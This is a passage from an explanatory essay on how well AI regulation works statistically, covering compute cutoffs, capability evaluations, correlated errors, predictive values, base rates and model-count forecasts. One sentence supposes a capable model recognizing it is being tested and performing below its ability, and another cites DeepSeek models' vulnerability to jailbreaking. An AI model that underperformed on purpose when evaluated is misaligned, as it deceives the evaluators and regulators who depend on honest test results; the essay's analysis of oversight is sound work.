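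Ten patients are too few to establish how strong the link is. With 9 positive on one test and 8 on the other, either 7 or 8 had to be positive on both. If it had been 7, the correlation would have been about −0.17, so one patient's result makes the difference between a strong positive link and a weak negative one. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for cancers that hospital records might have missed, their estimate was 0.56, with a 95% credible interval from 0.07 to 0.93.

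Repeating an evaluation and acting on either positive result may detect fewer additional dangerous models than expected if both tests miss the same ones. Fanshawe and colleagues calculated that two independent tests, each with 90% sensitivity, would give a patient with cancer a 99% chance of at least one positive result. In the actual data, the figure stayed at 90% because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed.

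A larger comparison comes from Böttcher and colleagues, who examined all 36 pairs of nine COVID-19 antibody tests. Among infected people, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often, on average, as independence predicts. That is a strong link, since the ratio for two tests with 70% sensitivity cannot exceed 1.43. (The nine tests had median sensitivities from 55% to 70%, and less sensitive pairs can reach higher ratios.)

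Unlike these tests, which resemble each other, a compute screen and a capability evaluation measure quite different things. That difference may help, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, studied three tests for paratuberculosis, a bacterial gut disease, in 1,197 sheep. Two of the tests detect antibodies in blood, and the third detects bacterial DNA in faeces. Earlier researchers had often assumed that antibody and bacterial tests were independent. In the statistical model that best fitted the sheep data, the results of the two antibody tests were correlated among infected animals, and the results of all three tests were correlated among uninfected ones. Using different methods seems to have prevented the antibody and DNA tests from sharing misses, but not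 from sharing false alarms. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no perfect test for infection and had to infer which sheep were infected from the pattern of results.

### Which direction to expect for AI

These medical results show that dependence is common, but we cannot infer its sign for AI models from them. A patient's two test results are usually both consequences of the disease, whereas training compute is one of the causes of a model's capabilities. Compute will be related to the evaluation's errors only if dangerous models trained with more compute are easier or harder to test than those trained with less.

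Dangerous models above the cutoff may be easier to detect than those below it. More compute tends to produce more capable models, so a dangerous model above the cutoff might be far more capable than the definition of danger requires, and a simple test might reveal this. A small model might give dangerous help only after fine-tuning, with the right tools and a skilled user, and evaluators who skipped any of these would miss the danger. The covariance would then be positive, as in the invented example. But the scaling evidence concerns what models can do, and the claim that evaluators detect dangerous ability more reliably in larger models is conjecture.

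Overall sensitivity could also be lower than the product formula predicts, if the evaluation detects a smaller share of large dangerous models than of small ones. Large models cost more to run and fine-tune, so evaluators with a fixed budget can try fewer ways of bringing out a hidden ability. A more capable model might also recognize that it is being tested and perform below its ability. A model that is dangerous despite its low training compute probably gained its ability in some other way, such as from specialized training data. If a developer built a small model specifically to design pathogens, a test of that skill might identify it at once.

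A positive covariance seems more plausible for evaluations that make little effort to bring out hidden abilities, because they will mostly find the obvious cases. With more thorough evaluations, the difficulty of testing large models could matter more. Comparing the same evaluation's detection rates for models known to be dangerous on both sides of the cutoff would show the sign of the covariance. If the rate is higher above the cutoff, the covariance is positive. Until someone makes that comparison, a regulator who knows only the two overall sensitivities should report the range and not just the product.

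### Overall specificity and shared false alarms

Using both stages raises the regime's specificity, because either the screen or the evaluation can clear a harmless model. In the invented example, the screen clears 945 of the 980 harmless models because they fall below the cutoff, and the evaluation clears 28 of the remaining 35. The regime therefore clears 973 of the 980, for an overall specificity of about 99.3%, and wrongly marks 7 as dangerous.

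Dependence can make this second check much less useful than it appears. Suppose the evaluation would be wrongly positive for 49 of all 980 harmless models, or 5%. If the errors of the two stages were independent, it would be positive for 5% of the 35 harmless models above the cutoff, which is fewer than 2. Suppose instead that it is positive for 7 of those 35, or 20%, and would be positive for 42 of the 945 below the cutoff, or about 4%. The regime then raises four times as many false alarms as the product formula predicts. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) state in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that, in general, a positive dependence in specificity makes tests in series less specific than they would be if independent.

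The covariance for harmless models is only about 0.005, compared with 0.075 for dangerous models. Yet the smaller covariance multiplies false alarms by four, while the larger one increases detections by only a seventh, from 10.5 to 12. False-positive rates are usually small, so their product is tiny and even a slight correction can exceed it. The actual combined rate is at most the product multiplied by 1 divided by the larger of the two individual rates. This multiplier is 1.33 for sensitivities of 75% and 70%, but 20 for false-positive rates of 3.6% and 5%. In the worst case, the evaluation would be positive for all 35 flagged harmless models, and overall specificity would be no better than the screen's 96.4%.

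The COVID-19 example from Pokharel and colleagues is similarly lopsided. If we drop only the assumption of independence, the two tests together could find between 12,000 and 14,000 of the 20,000 infections, close to the 12,600 they predicted. They also predicted 48 false alarms, but the number could be anywhere from 0 to 1,600.

Shared false alarms were also common in the faecal test data. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 were positive on the first test and 111 on the second. If the two results were independent, about 11 patients would have been positive on both, but Fanshawe and colleagues report 63. Requiring a second positive result would have cleared about half of the 129 false alarms, instead of the more than 90% expected under independence. Specificity would have risen from 90.1% to 95.2% rather than 99.2%. The correlation, 0.479, was lower than among the cancer patients, but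 it was estimated from far more people and had a much greater effect. The false alarms probably recur because the test detects blood, not cancer, so patients who often bleed for other reasons tend to test positive repeatedly.

An evaluation could have a comparable flaw. If it tests general knowledge of biology as a proxy for the ability to help make a weapon, a harmless model with broad knowledge may score high enough to count as dangerous. Such models are likely to have used a lot of training compute, so the screen and the evaluation would both tend to flag models with high general ability, and the evaluation would often confirm the screen's false alarms. This is also conjecture, but evaluators could check it by running the test on large and small models that they know to be harmless.

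Repeating the same evaluation would do little to solve the problem. If the 7 harmless models tested positive because of their broad knowledge, all 7 would probably test positive again. A retest would clear 5 or 6 of them if each instead had a 20% chance of a false positive regardless of its earlier result. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not provide an independent observation, and recommends following a positive result with a different test where one is available. For an AI model, that might mean following a written exam with a trial of whether people can complete a safe but comparably difficult laboratory task with the model's help. Broad knowledge alone would be less likely to produce a false positive on both tests, although a dangerous model would also have to test positive twice for the regime to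 catch it.

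## How likely is a flagged model to be dangerous?

In the invented example, the regime clears 99.3% of harmless models, yet 7 of the 19 models it marks as dangerous are harmless, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. The false-positive rate of 0.7% gives 7 false alarms among 980 harmless models, and the sensitivity of 60% gives 12 detections among 20 dangerous ones. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a model that has tested positive needs the PPV, which is 12/19 or about 63%. The PPV depends on the ratio of harmless to dangerous models as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

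### Bayes' theorem, one stage at a time

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let p be the base rate, Se a test's sensitivity and FPR its false-positive rate. Then p × Se is the share of all models that are dangerous and test positive, and (1 − p) × FPR is the share that are harmless and test positive. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × FPR)

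In the invented example, p is 2%, Se is 75% and FPR is 35/980, or about 3.6%. The PPV is therefore 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.035), or 30%, which matches the direct count of 15 dangerous models among 50 flagged ones.

Evaluators test only flagged models, so that 30% is the base rate for the next stage. Of the flagged models, 12 of the 15 dangerous ones test positive (a sensitivity of 80%), as do 7 of the other 35 (a false-positive rate of 20%). The formula gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), so a flagged model that tests positive has about a 63% chance of being dangerous.

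The same calculation is easier with *odds*, the number of dangerous models for each harmless one. A positive result multiplies the odds by the test's *likelihood ratio*, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The screen's ratio is 75% divided by 3.6%, or exactly 21 using the unrounded false-positive rate, and the evaluation's is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. A positive screen therefore raises the odds from 1:49 to 21:49, or 3:7, and a positive evaluation then raises them to 12:7. For a negative result, the likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous models that test negative divided by the share of harmless models that do. For the evaluation this is 20% divided by 80%, so passing it cuts a model's odds to a quarter of their previous value.

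| Invented example | Dangerous : harmless | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 20 : 980 | 2% |
| Below the cutoff | 5 : 945 | 0.5% |
| Above the cutoff | 15 : 35 | 30% |
| Above the cutoff, evaluation negative | 3 : 28 | 10% |
| Above the cutoff, evaluation positive | 12 : 7 | 63% |

Evaluators have to measure the evaluation's likelihood ratio on flagged models. If they had tested all 1,000 models in the invented example, they would have found a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, for a ratio of 14. Multiplying 3:7 by 14 gives odds of 6:1, or a PPV of 86%. The true PPV is 63%, mostly because the two stages tend to raise false alarms on the same models.

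### When dangerous models are rarer

The next table shows the average results for 10,000 models at different base rates. These results assume that the regime's overall sensitivity stays at 60% and its overall false-positive rate at 7 in 980, as in the invented example.

| Base rate (invented) | Dangerous models found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 | 71 | 14% |
| 2% | 120 | 70 | 63% |
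| 10% | 600 | 64 | 90% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the models are harmless in every row. Detections rise fiftyfold, in proportion to the number of dangerous models. With these error rates, false alarms outnumber detections whenever fewer than 1 in 85 models (about 1.2%) are dangerous.

When a dangerous capability is very rare, the PPV depends mainly on how seldom the regime flags harmless models. At a base rate of 0.2%, finding every dangerous model without changing the false-positive rate would raise the PPV only from 14% to 22%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the PPV from 14% to 63%, even if sensitivity stayed at 60%.

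The table also assumes that the error rates don't depend on the base rate, which may be false for AI. If dangerous models become more common because models in general are improving, more harmless models will probably fall just short of the definition of dangerous, and evaluators are more likely to misjudge those. The false-positive rate would then rise with the base rate, and the PPV would improve less than the table implies.

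Restricting a flagged model can be worthwhile even when the PPV is low. At a base rate of 0.2%, a regulator who restricted every model that tested positive would restrict about six harmless models for each dangerous one. If the restriction prevents the harm, this is worthwhile as long as leaving one dangerous model unrestricted is more than six times as bad as restricting one harmless model. For a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, the ratio could be far greater than six. The ratio also depends on the restriction. Delaying a release by a month while evaluators run a different test harms a developer much less than a permanent ban does, so a PPV of 14% may be enough for a delay but too low for a ban. A PPV of 90% would give the regulator a better case for acting on the first positive result.

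The PPV also depends on the capability being tested. The same 50 flagged models might include many that can find software vulnerabilities and hardly any that can help to design a pathogen. Evaluations for the two capabilities would then have very different PPVs even if their error rates were identical. A regulator who attached the same penalty to a positive result on either would treat the developers of harmless models much more harshly in the pathogen evaluation.

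### What a negative result leaves open

In the invented example, 5 of the 950 models below the cutoff are dangerous, or about 0.5%. Those 5 are a quarter of all the dangerous models. The first figure can reassure a company choosing one small model to use, but a legislator who wants to know how much danger the law doesn't cover needs the second. The two figures differ so much because the group below the cutoff is large enough that even a small probability of danger produces 5 dangerous models.

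Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warn that models below California's cutoff of 10^26 FLOP are "not necessarily risk free". They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were below the cutoff. Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking and to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Those tests examined safeguards, so they don't establish that the models have a dangerous capability, but they suggest that a malicious user could more easily get at one if it exists.

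A flagged model that passes the evaluation can still be much more likely to be dangerous than an untested model below the cutoff. In the invented example, 3 of the 31 flagged models that tested negative are dangerous, or about 10%. That is about five times the rate among all 1,000 models and 18 times the rate among untested models below the cutoff. A negative result lowers the probability that a flagged model is dangerous from 30% to 10%, which is still high because danger is common in the flagged group. To lower it to the rate among untested models below the cutoff, the evaluation would need a sensitivity of about 99%, assuming that its specificity stayed at 80%.

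The *negative predictive value*, the share of models not marked dangerous that are harmless, could also mislead regulators. The regime leaves 981 models unmarked and 973 of them are harmless, so its negative predictive value is 99.2%. If the regulator had marked nothing, the figure would have been 98%. When the base rate is low, almost any group of models is mostly harmless, so a high negative predictive value is weak evidence that a regime works.

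### Which models should count?

The choice of population affects the whole regime's figures as well as the screen's. If someone adds 9,000 tiny harmless models, all below the cutoff, to the 1,000 in the invented example, the base rate falls and specificity rises, but the regime still finds 12 dangerous models and raises 7 false alarms. Other choices change sensitivity. If a regulator counts only the 50 flagged models, the calculation leaves out the dangerous ones below the cutoff, and sensitivity appears to be 80%. Users might instead make ten fine-tuned copies of one of the small dangerous models, all of them dangerous and below the cutoff. Counting these copies separately raises the number of dangerous models to 30 and lowers sensitivity to 40%.

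| Invented example: population counted | Base rate | Overall sensitivity | Overall specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 models | 2% | 60% | 99.3% | 63% |
| With 9,000 tiny harmless models added | 0.2% | 60% | 99.93% | 63% |
| Only the 50 flagged models | 30% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| With ten dangerous copies of a small model added | 3% | 40% | 99.3% | 63% |

The PPV is the same in every row because these choices don't affect the 19 models that test positive. In the earlier table, the PPV was 14% at a base rate of 0.2% because that table held the false-positive rate at 7 in 980. Here, including the 9,000 tiny models lowers that rate to 7 in 9,980, because they never reach the evaluators and so cannot cause false alarms.

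The base rate and the error rates therefore have to describe the same population. The PPV is 63% for both populations, but an analyst who combined the base rate of the 10,000 models with the false-positive rate of the original 1,000 would calculate 14%. Combining the base rate of the original 1,000 with the false-positive rate of the 10,000 would give 95%.

The PPV does depend on how models *above* the cutoff are counted. If 5 of the 12 dangerous models that tested positive in the invented example are versions of one base model, an analyst who counts them as one will find 8 dangerous models among 15 positives, a PPV of 53%. It makes sense to count versions separately if a regulator must decide on each one, and as one model if a single decision covers them all.

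Counts of real models involve the same choices. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, has a database of more than 3,600 models dating back to 1950 and defines several groups within it. A "notable" model has, for example, advanced the state of the art, attracted more than 1,000 citations or had over a million monthly users. A "large-scale" model used more than 10^23 FLOP, and a "frontier" model was among the top five by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI didn't design any of these groups to measure the errors of a law. Counting the whole database would make almost any screen's specificity look excellent, because it includes thousands of models that nobody would think of regulating.

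The choice of which models to count has a large effect on the base rate, even for fairly recent models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. If every dangerous model were notable, the base rate among the 156 would be about twice the base rate among the 324. The paper also counts training runs and ignores later refinements. It therefore treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. If a dangerous capability appears only after such refinement, this method could leave out the version that has it. A regulator comparing two cutoffs should at least use the same population and the same rule for counting versions for both.

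### How many real models are above the cutoffs?

Epoch AI has also listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's cutoff, and 22 more that it believes fall below the cutoff but can't confidently rule out. It looked at recent releases from leading companies, the top scorers on benchmarks and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Many of the estimates are rough because developers often don't publish the details. Only two models have a point estimate above 10^26, the American states' cutoff: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Several others have no numerical estimate, so more than two may have exceeded that cutoff.

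The list stops around mid-2025, so its count is out of date. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP, though they expected other major companies to cross that line soon. Epoch AI more recently listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest *known* training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. David Sacks's figure for leading models was about twice that, roughly 10^27, and secrecy about newer models could explain the difference.

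Two forecasts help fill the gap by estimating how many models of different sizes developers will train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much computation will go to AI, estimates the share that developers will spend on training models for release, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI starts with the largest training run, projecting its investment, hardware efficiency and length, and then uses historical data to estimate how many smaller models will accompany it.

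| Date | Source | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (estimate) | Epoch AI | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2 with point estimates |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Epoch AI | not given here | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
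| Start of 2030 (forecast) | Epoch AI | not given here | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% prediction intervals, while Epoch's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. The two forecasts are nearly the same for the start of 2027 but diverge afterwards. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2027 is 47 models above 10^26, while Epoch projects about 80 by 2028.

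The two forecasts' early agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. Both therefore tend to undercount, especially once a cutoff is so far below the largest models that those just above it are no longer notable. Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed value. But they had also used those years to fit the method, so the test was easy.

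Neither forecast is a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example, and that it might regulate companies that modify someone else's model, though the forecast leaves them out. An official European count is possible because Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting confidential business information. Even that list would differ from a count of models above 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can exempt models above that threshold and add models below it.

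### What happens to PPV as more models cross a fixed cutoff?

Both forecasts imply that a fixed cutoff will flag many more models each year. Whether this makes a positive result less credible depends on how many of the newly flagged models are dangerous. Suppose, in the invented example, that developers train another 50 models above the cutoff, and that the evaluation still gives a positive result for 80% of dangerous flagged models and 20% of harmless ones.

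Adding the 50 models raises the PPV only if more than 30% of them are dangerous, since that is the share among the models already flagged. If all 50 are harmless, false alarms rise from 7 to 17 while detections stay at 12, so the PPV falls from 63% to 41%. If 15 are dangerous, detections and false alarms both double and the PPV stays at 63%. If 30 are dangerous, detections rise to 36 and false alarms to 11, so the PPV rises to 77%.

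Some of the new models that the screen flags will probably be harmless for most purposes. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which seem unlikely to give anyone expert help with a biological weapon. (Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover such models.) As computing gets cheaper, more developers will be able to afford large training runs for specialized models like these, and evaluators could mistake each harmless one they test for a dangerous one.

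Better training methods could have the opposite effect. Epoch cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP could therefore match an earlier run of about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A model just above the cutoff might be more capable than any model that existed when legislators chose the cutoff, even if it is unremarkable beside the largest models of its day. If "dangerous" refers to a fixed capability, the dangerous share of newly flagged models could therefore rise. If the definition instead rises with the state of the art, as the EU's "high impact capabilities" does, newly flagged models will fall further short of it over time, and the PPV is likely to decline.

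Kumar and Manning also consider a cutoff that moves with the largest training run. Their median forecast is that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay at about 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the evaluators' workload steady, and possibly the PPV high, since the flagged models would always be among the largest. But a dangerous model stays just as dangerous after the cutoff rises above its training compute, so the number of misses could grow even while the PPV stays high.

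### The missing base rate

There is no accepted base rate for dangerous models. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will cross each cutoff, as does Epoch AI, but neither estimates how many will be dangerous. Estimating the base rate would require an agreed definition of the dangerous capability, an agreed population of models, and thorough tests of a representative sample from both sides of the cutoff. Anyone who quotes a positive predictive value (PPV) for a real regime is therefore assuming a base rate, and should state it or, better, give the PPV for several base rates.

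Evaluators could estimate the base rate among *flagged* models from their own results if they knew the evaluation's error rates. The share of flagged models that test positive is p × Se + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is now the base rate among flagged models. Solving for p gives

p = (share testing positive − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

In the invented example, 19 of the 50 flagged models (38%) test positive. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the estimated share of flagged models that are dangerous, p, is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 30%, which matches the true share.

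The answer is very sensitive to the error rates. If evaluators wrongly believed that the false-positive rate was 10%, they would estimate from the same 19 positive results that 40% of flagged models were dangerous and that the PPV was 84%. If they believed it was 30%, they would estimate 16% and 34%. With only a few dozen flagged models, chance would add further uncertainty, because a handful more or fewer positives would shift the estimate considerably.

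A regulator also learns nothing from this method about models below the cutoff. The evaluators would see the same 19 positives among the 50 flagged models whether none, 5 or 100 of the other 950 were dangerous.

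## What share of dangerous models does a FLOP cutoff catch?

No one appears to have published an estimate of the share of dangerous models that any real FLOP cutoff catches. An estimate would require a list of models, above and below the cutoff, that are known to have a specified dangerous capability, along with the training compute of each. Heim and Koessler come closest. They describe most of the models that a cutoff filters out as "highly unlikely" to pose risks of large-scale harm, but they give no number.

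The available evidence is indirect. A cutoff will miss dangerous models if ability varies a lot among models with similar compute, if people count compute wrongly or by too narrow a rule, or if better training methods let small runs achieve what once required large ones. How much these misses matter depends on what the cutoff is supposed to catch.

### All dangerous models, or the first one?

The screen's sensitivity is the share of all dangerous models that it catches. Defenders of compute cutoffs mostly make a different claim, that the *first* model with a new dangerous capability will be above the cutoff. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes this argument about capabilities that no model has yet but one may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most capable language models had consistently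 been those trained with the most compute, so a new capability would probably appear first in a model larger than any before it. The article therefore suggests a cutoff between the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4 and the amount then expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the cutoff, and regulators could raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

A cutoff can catch the first dangerous model but have low sensitivity, or the reverse. Suppose, in the invented example, that the first 10 dangerous models released are all above the cutoff and the next 10 are split evenly above and below it. The screen catches the first dangerous model, and its sensitivity is 15/20, or 75%. If developers then release 20 more dangerous models, all below the cutoff, sensitivity falls to 15/40, or 37.5%. If one of the small models among the first 20 had been released first, the regulator would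 have had no warning, but sensitivity for those 20 would still have been 75%.

A regulator that catches the first model learns that the capability exists while few people have access to it. That leaves time to prepare defences or lower the cutoff. The regulator also depends less on any single evaluation. If each flagged dangerous model has an 80% chance of testing positive, independently of the others, the chance that evaluators miss the first three is 0.8%. The true chance is probably higher, because the earliest models with a capability may all have it only barely. The value of an early warning depends on the harm. Software companies can repair vulnerabilities before hackers get an equally good model, but no comparable repair exists for most of the ways someone might spread a pathogen.

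The article in Transformer concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter misses, and it leaves aside what to do once an ability has spread to smaller models. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommend using a cutoff to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of capability, which they expect to become harder as algorithms improve. That advice fits the first-appearance argument, but it gives little support to the claim that a cutoff will keep catching most dangerous models.

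### How closely does ability follow compute?

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in capability. The dangerous models most likely to fall below a cutoff are narrow biological tools, small models trained to imitate larger ones, and models that owe their ability to unusually good data or later refinement. Heim and Koessler report that biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower cutoff of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

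Critics argue that general-purpose models trained with similar amounts of compute also vary widely in capability. Cohere, which develops language models itself, makes this case in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), drawing on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of its research lab. Removing duplicate or poor training data can improve a model without more compute, as can fine-tuning it, giving it tools or letting it look things up. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. It expects a growing number of models well below the cutoff to be more capable than some above it. On that view, a cutoff's sensitivity is likely to be low, because small models are cheap to make and there are many more of them.

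The comparison is less damaging to a compute cutoff than it looks, because it uses parameters. Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute as

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, a token is a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens in training. A small model can therefore use as much compute as a much larger one if it trains on enough text. Falcon 180B is also the older model, so part of its deficit reflects a general improvement in methods. And neither model's score on a general benchmark shows whether it can do anything dangerous.

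In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) makes a stronger case by starting from particular harms. He considers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In the studies he collects, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and people could identify fake images made by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time. He also estimated the processing power needed to repeat past disinformation, fraud and phishing campaigns with such models, and found that nearly all of the campaigns would run on consumer-grade hardware.

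Puri measured the compute needed to run these models, but we can estimate their training compute with the formula above. A model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is far more than most developers use. If "dangerous" means able to power a phishing campaign, most of the dangerous models are probably below the cutoff, which makes its sensitivity very low. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this size could carry out the campaigns he simulated. We can also learn little from his results about expert-level help with a biological weapon, for which sensitivity could be high. A single sensitivity figure for a compute screen would hide this difference between capabilities.

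Heim and Koessler offer the best defence of a cutoff. They argue that later refinements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, and that some refinements work better on larger models. They suggest that a regulator could set the cutoff about ten times lower than otherwise seems necessary, to allow for refinements not yet invented. That margin might bring sensitivity close to 100% for a time for capabilities that only the strongest general-purpose models can reach. But refinements worth a 20-fold increase in compute, the top of the range they cite, would exceed it.

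### Who counts the operations, and which ones?

Measuring the screen's sensitivity requires knowing which models are above the cutoff, but developers often don't publish enough to tell. Epoch AI fills some of the gaps by inferring compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute among models whose compute is known, reads off the compute that a new model's score implies, and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

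An error of that size matters most near the cutoff. In two of Epoch's seven comparisons, the true figure was below 10^25 FLOP and the estimate was above it. One of these models, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores. Of the 33 models that Epoch places above the European cutoff, 25 have a numerical estimate, and 12 of those are within a factor of 2.2 of the cutoff. Epoch is confident about some of the 12 because it calculated their compute from published details. It couldn't rule out another 22 models, which would raise the total from 33 to 55 if all of them belonged above the cutoff.

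These errors are in estimates made by outsiders. A developer should be able to count operations much more accurately from its own records, so the law's screen may work better than outside researchers can show. But the developer still has to decide which operations belong to a model, and experts disagree about that. A joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI describes the main disputes.

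Some training text is *synthetic data*, meaning that another model wrote it. For phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as all of its pre-training. The EU's rules count this compute toward the model's total, but Executive Order 14110 did not. The EU's rules are still hard to apply in some cases, such as when one model filters another's data or builds the practice environments in which the other learns.

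*Distillation* is harder still. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" and gets much of the benefit of the teacher's training. Epoch AI and its co-writers give the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance using about 3% of the compute. Rules typically count only the student's own run. In an invented example, a teacher takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its student takes 4 × 10^24, which is below the European cutoff. A rule that added the teacher's compute would put the student well above the cutoff, but it would also flag every other student of that teacher, including ones too small to be dangerous.

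In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The main difficulty in counting this compute is deciding how much weight to give each operation. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. That training, together with more time to think about each question, raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48% to 77%. A simple sum of operations would barely reflect the improvement. The feedback that guides reinforcement learning often comes from separate "reward models", and existing rules tend to ignore the compute used for those as well.

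Expert advice on which compute to count has broadened. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. A broader count can only raise a model's total, so at a fixed cutoff it can increase the screen's sensitivity but never reduce it. It will also flag more harmless models.

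### How soon does an ability fall below the cutoff?

Even with a perfect count, a fixed cutoff becomes less sensitive to a given capability as training methods improve. Suppose that a capability first requires C operations, that the cutoff is K, and that better algorithms divide the compute required by r each year. After t years the requirement is C / r^t. Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives

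t = log(C / K) / log(r)

Suppose a capability first needs 10^26 FLOP and the cutoff is 10^25, so C/K is 10. The requirement falls to the cutoff after log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years, if r is 3, and after about 1.3 years if r is 6.

In its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI cites estimates of r from 1.8 to 5.3, a range whose geometric midpoint is about 3. The table also includes a capability that first needs 10^27 FLOP, roughly what David Sacks says leading models now use.

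| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Years from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The table includes a 10-fold row because two results suggest faster change, although neither is an estimate of r. Puri analysed more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about 10-fold in a year. The training compute needed may have fallen less, because developers have been training small models on more and more text. A score of 35% was also middling, since the top score was 52%. Puri adds that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks.

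The compute needed for a capability can also fall in a single jump. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. A jump of that size would lower the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at once, while a steady 3-fold annual decline would take about two years. Heim and Koessler, writing a few months before these techniques appeared, expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

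The formula gives the earliest date at which a developer using the best methods could train a model with the same capability below the cutoff, but someone still has to train it. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above the cutoff will also grow. Sensitivity falls only if the number of dangerous models grows by a larger proportion below the cutoff than above it. In the invented example, sensitivity would stay at 75% if both groups doubled, to 30 above and 10 below. If the group below grew to 30 instead, sensitivity would drop to 50%.

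A falling compute requirement does not always mean that the cutoff should fall equally fast. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how quickly the cutoff may need to fall, because defences may improve in the meantime and make the same capability less harmful. Better defences don't remove the capability, though, so a model that has it but falls below the cutoff still counts as a miss unless regulators also change the definition of "dangerous".

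### Did GPT-5 break the pattern?

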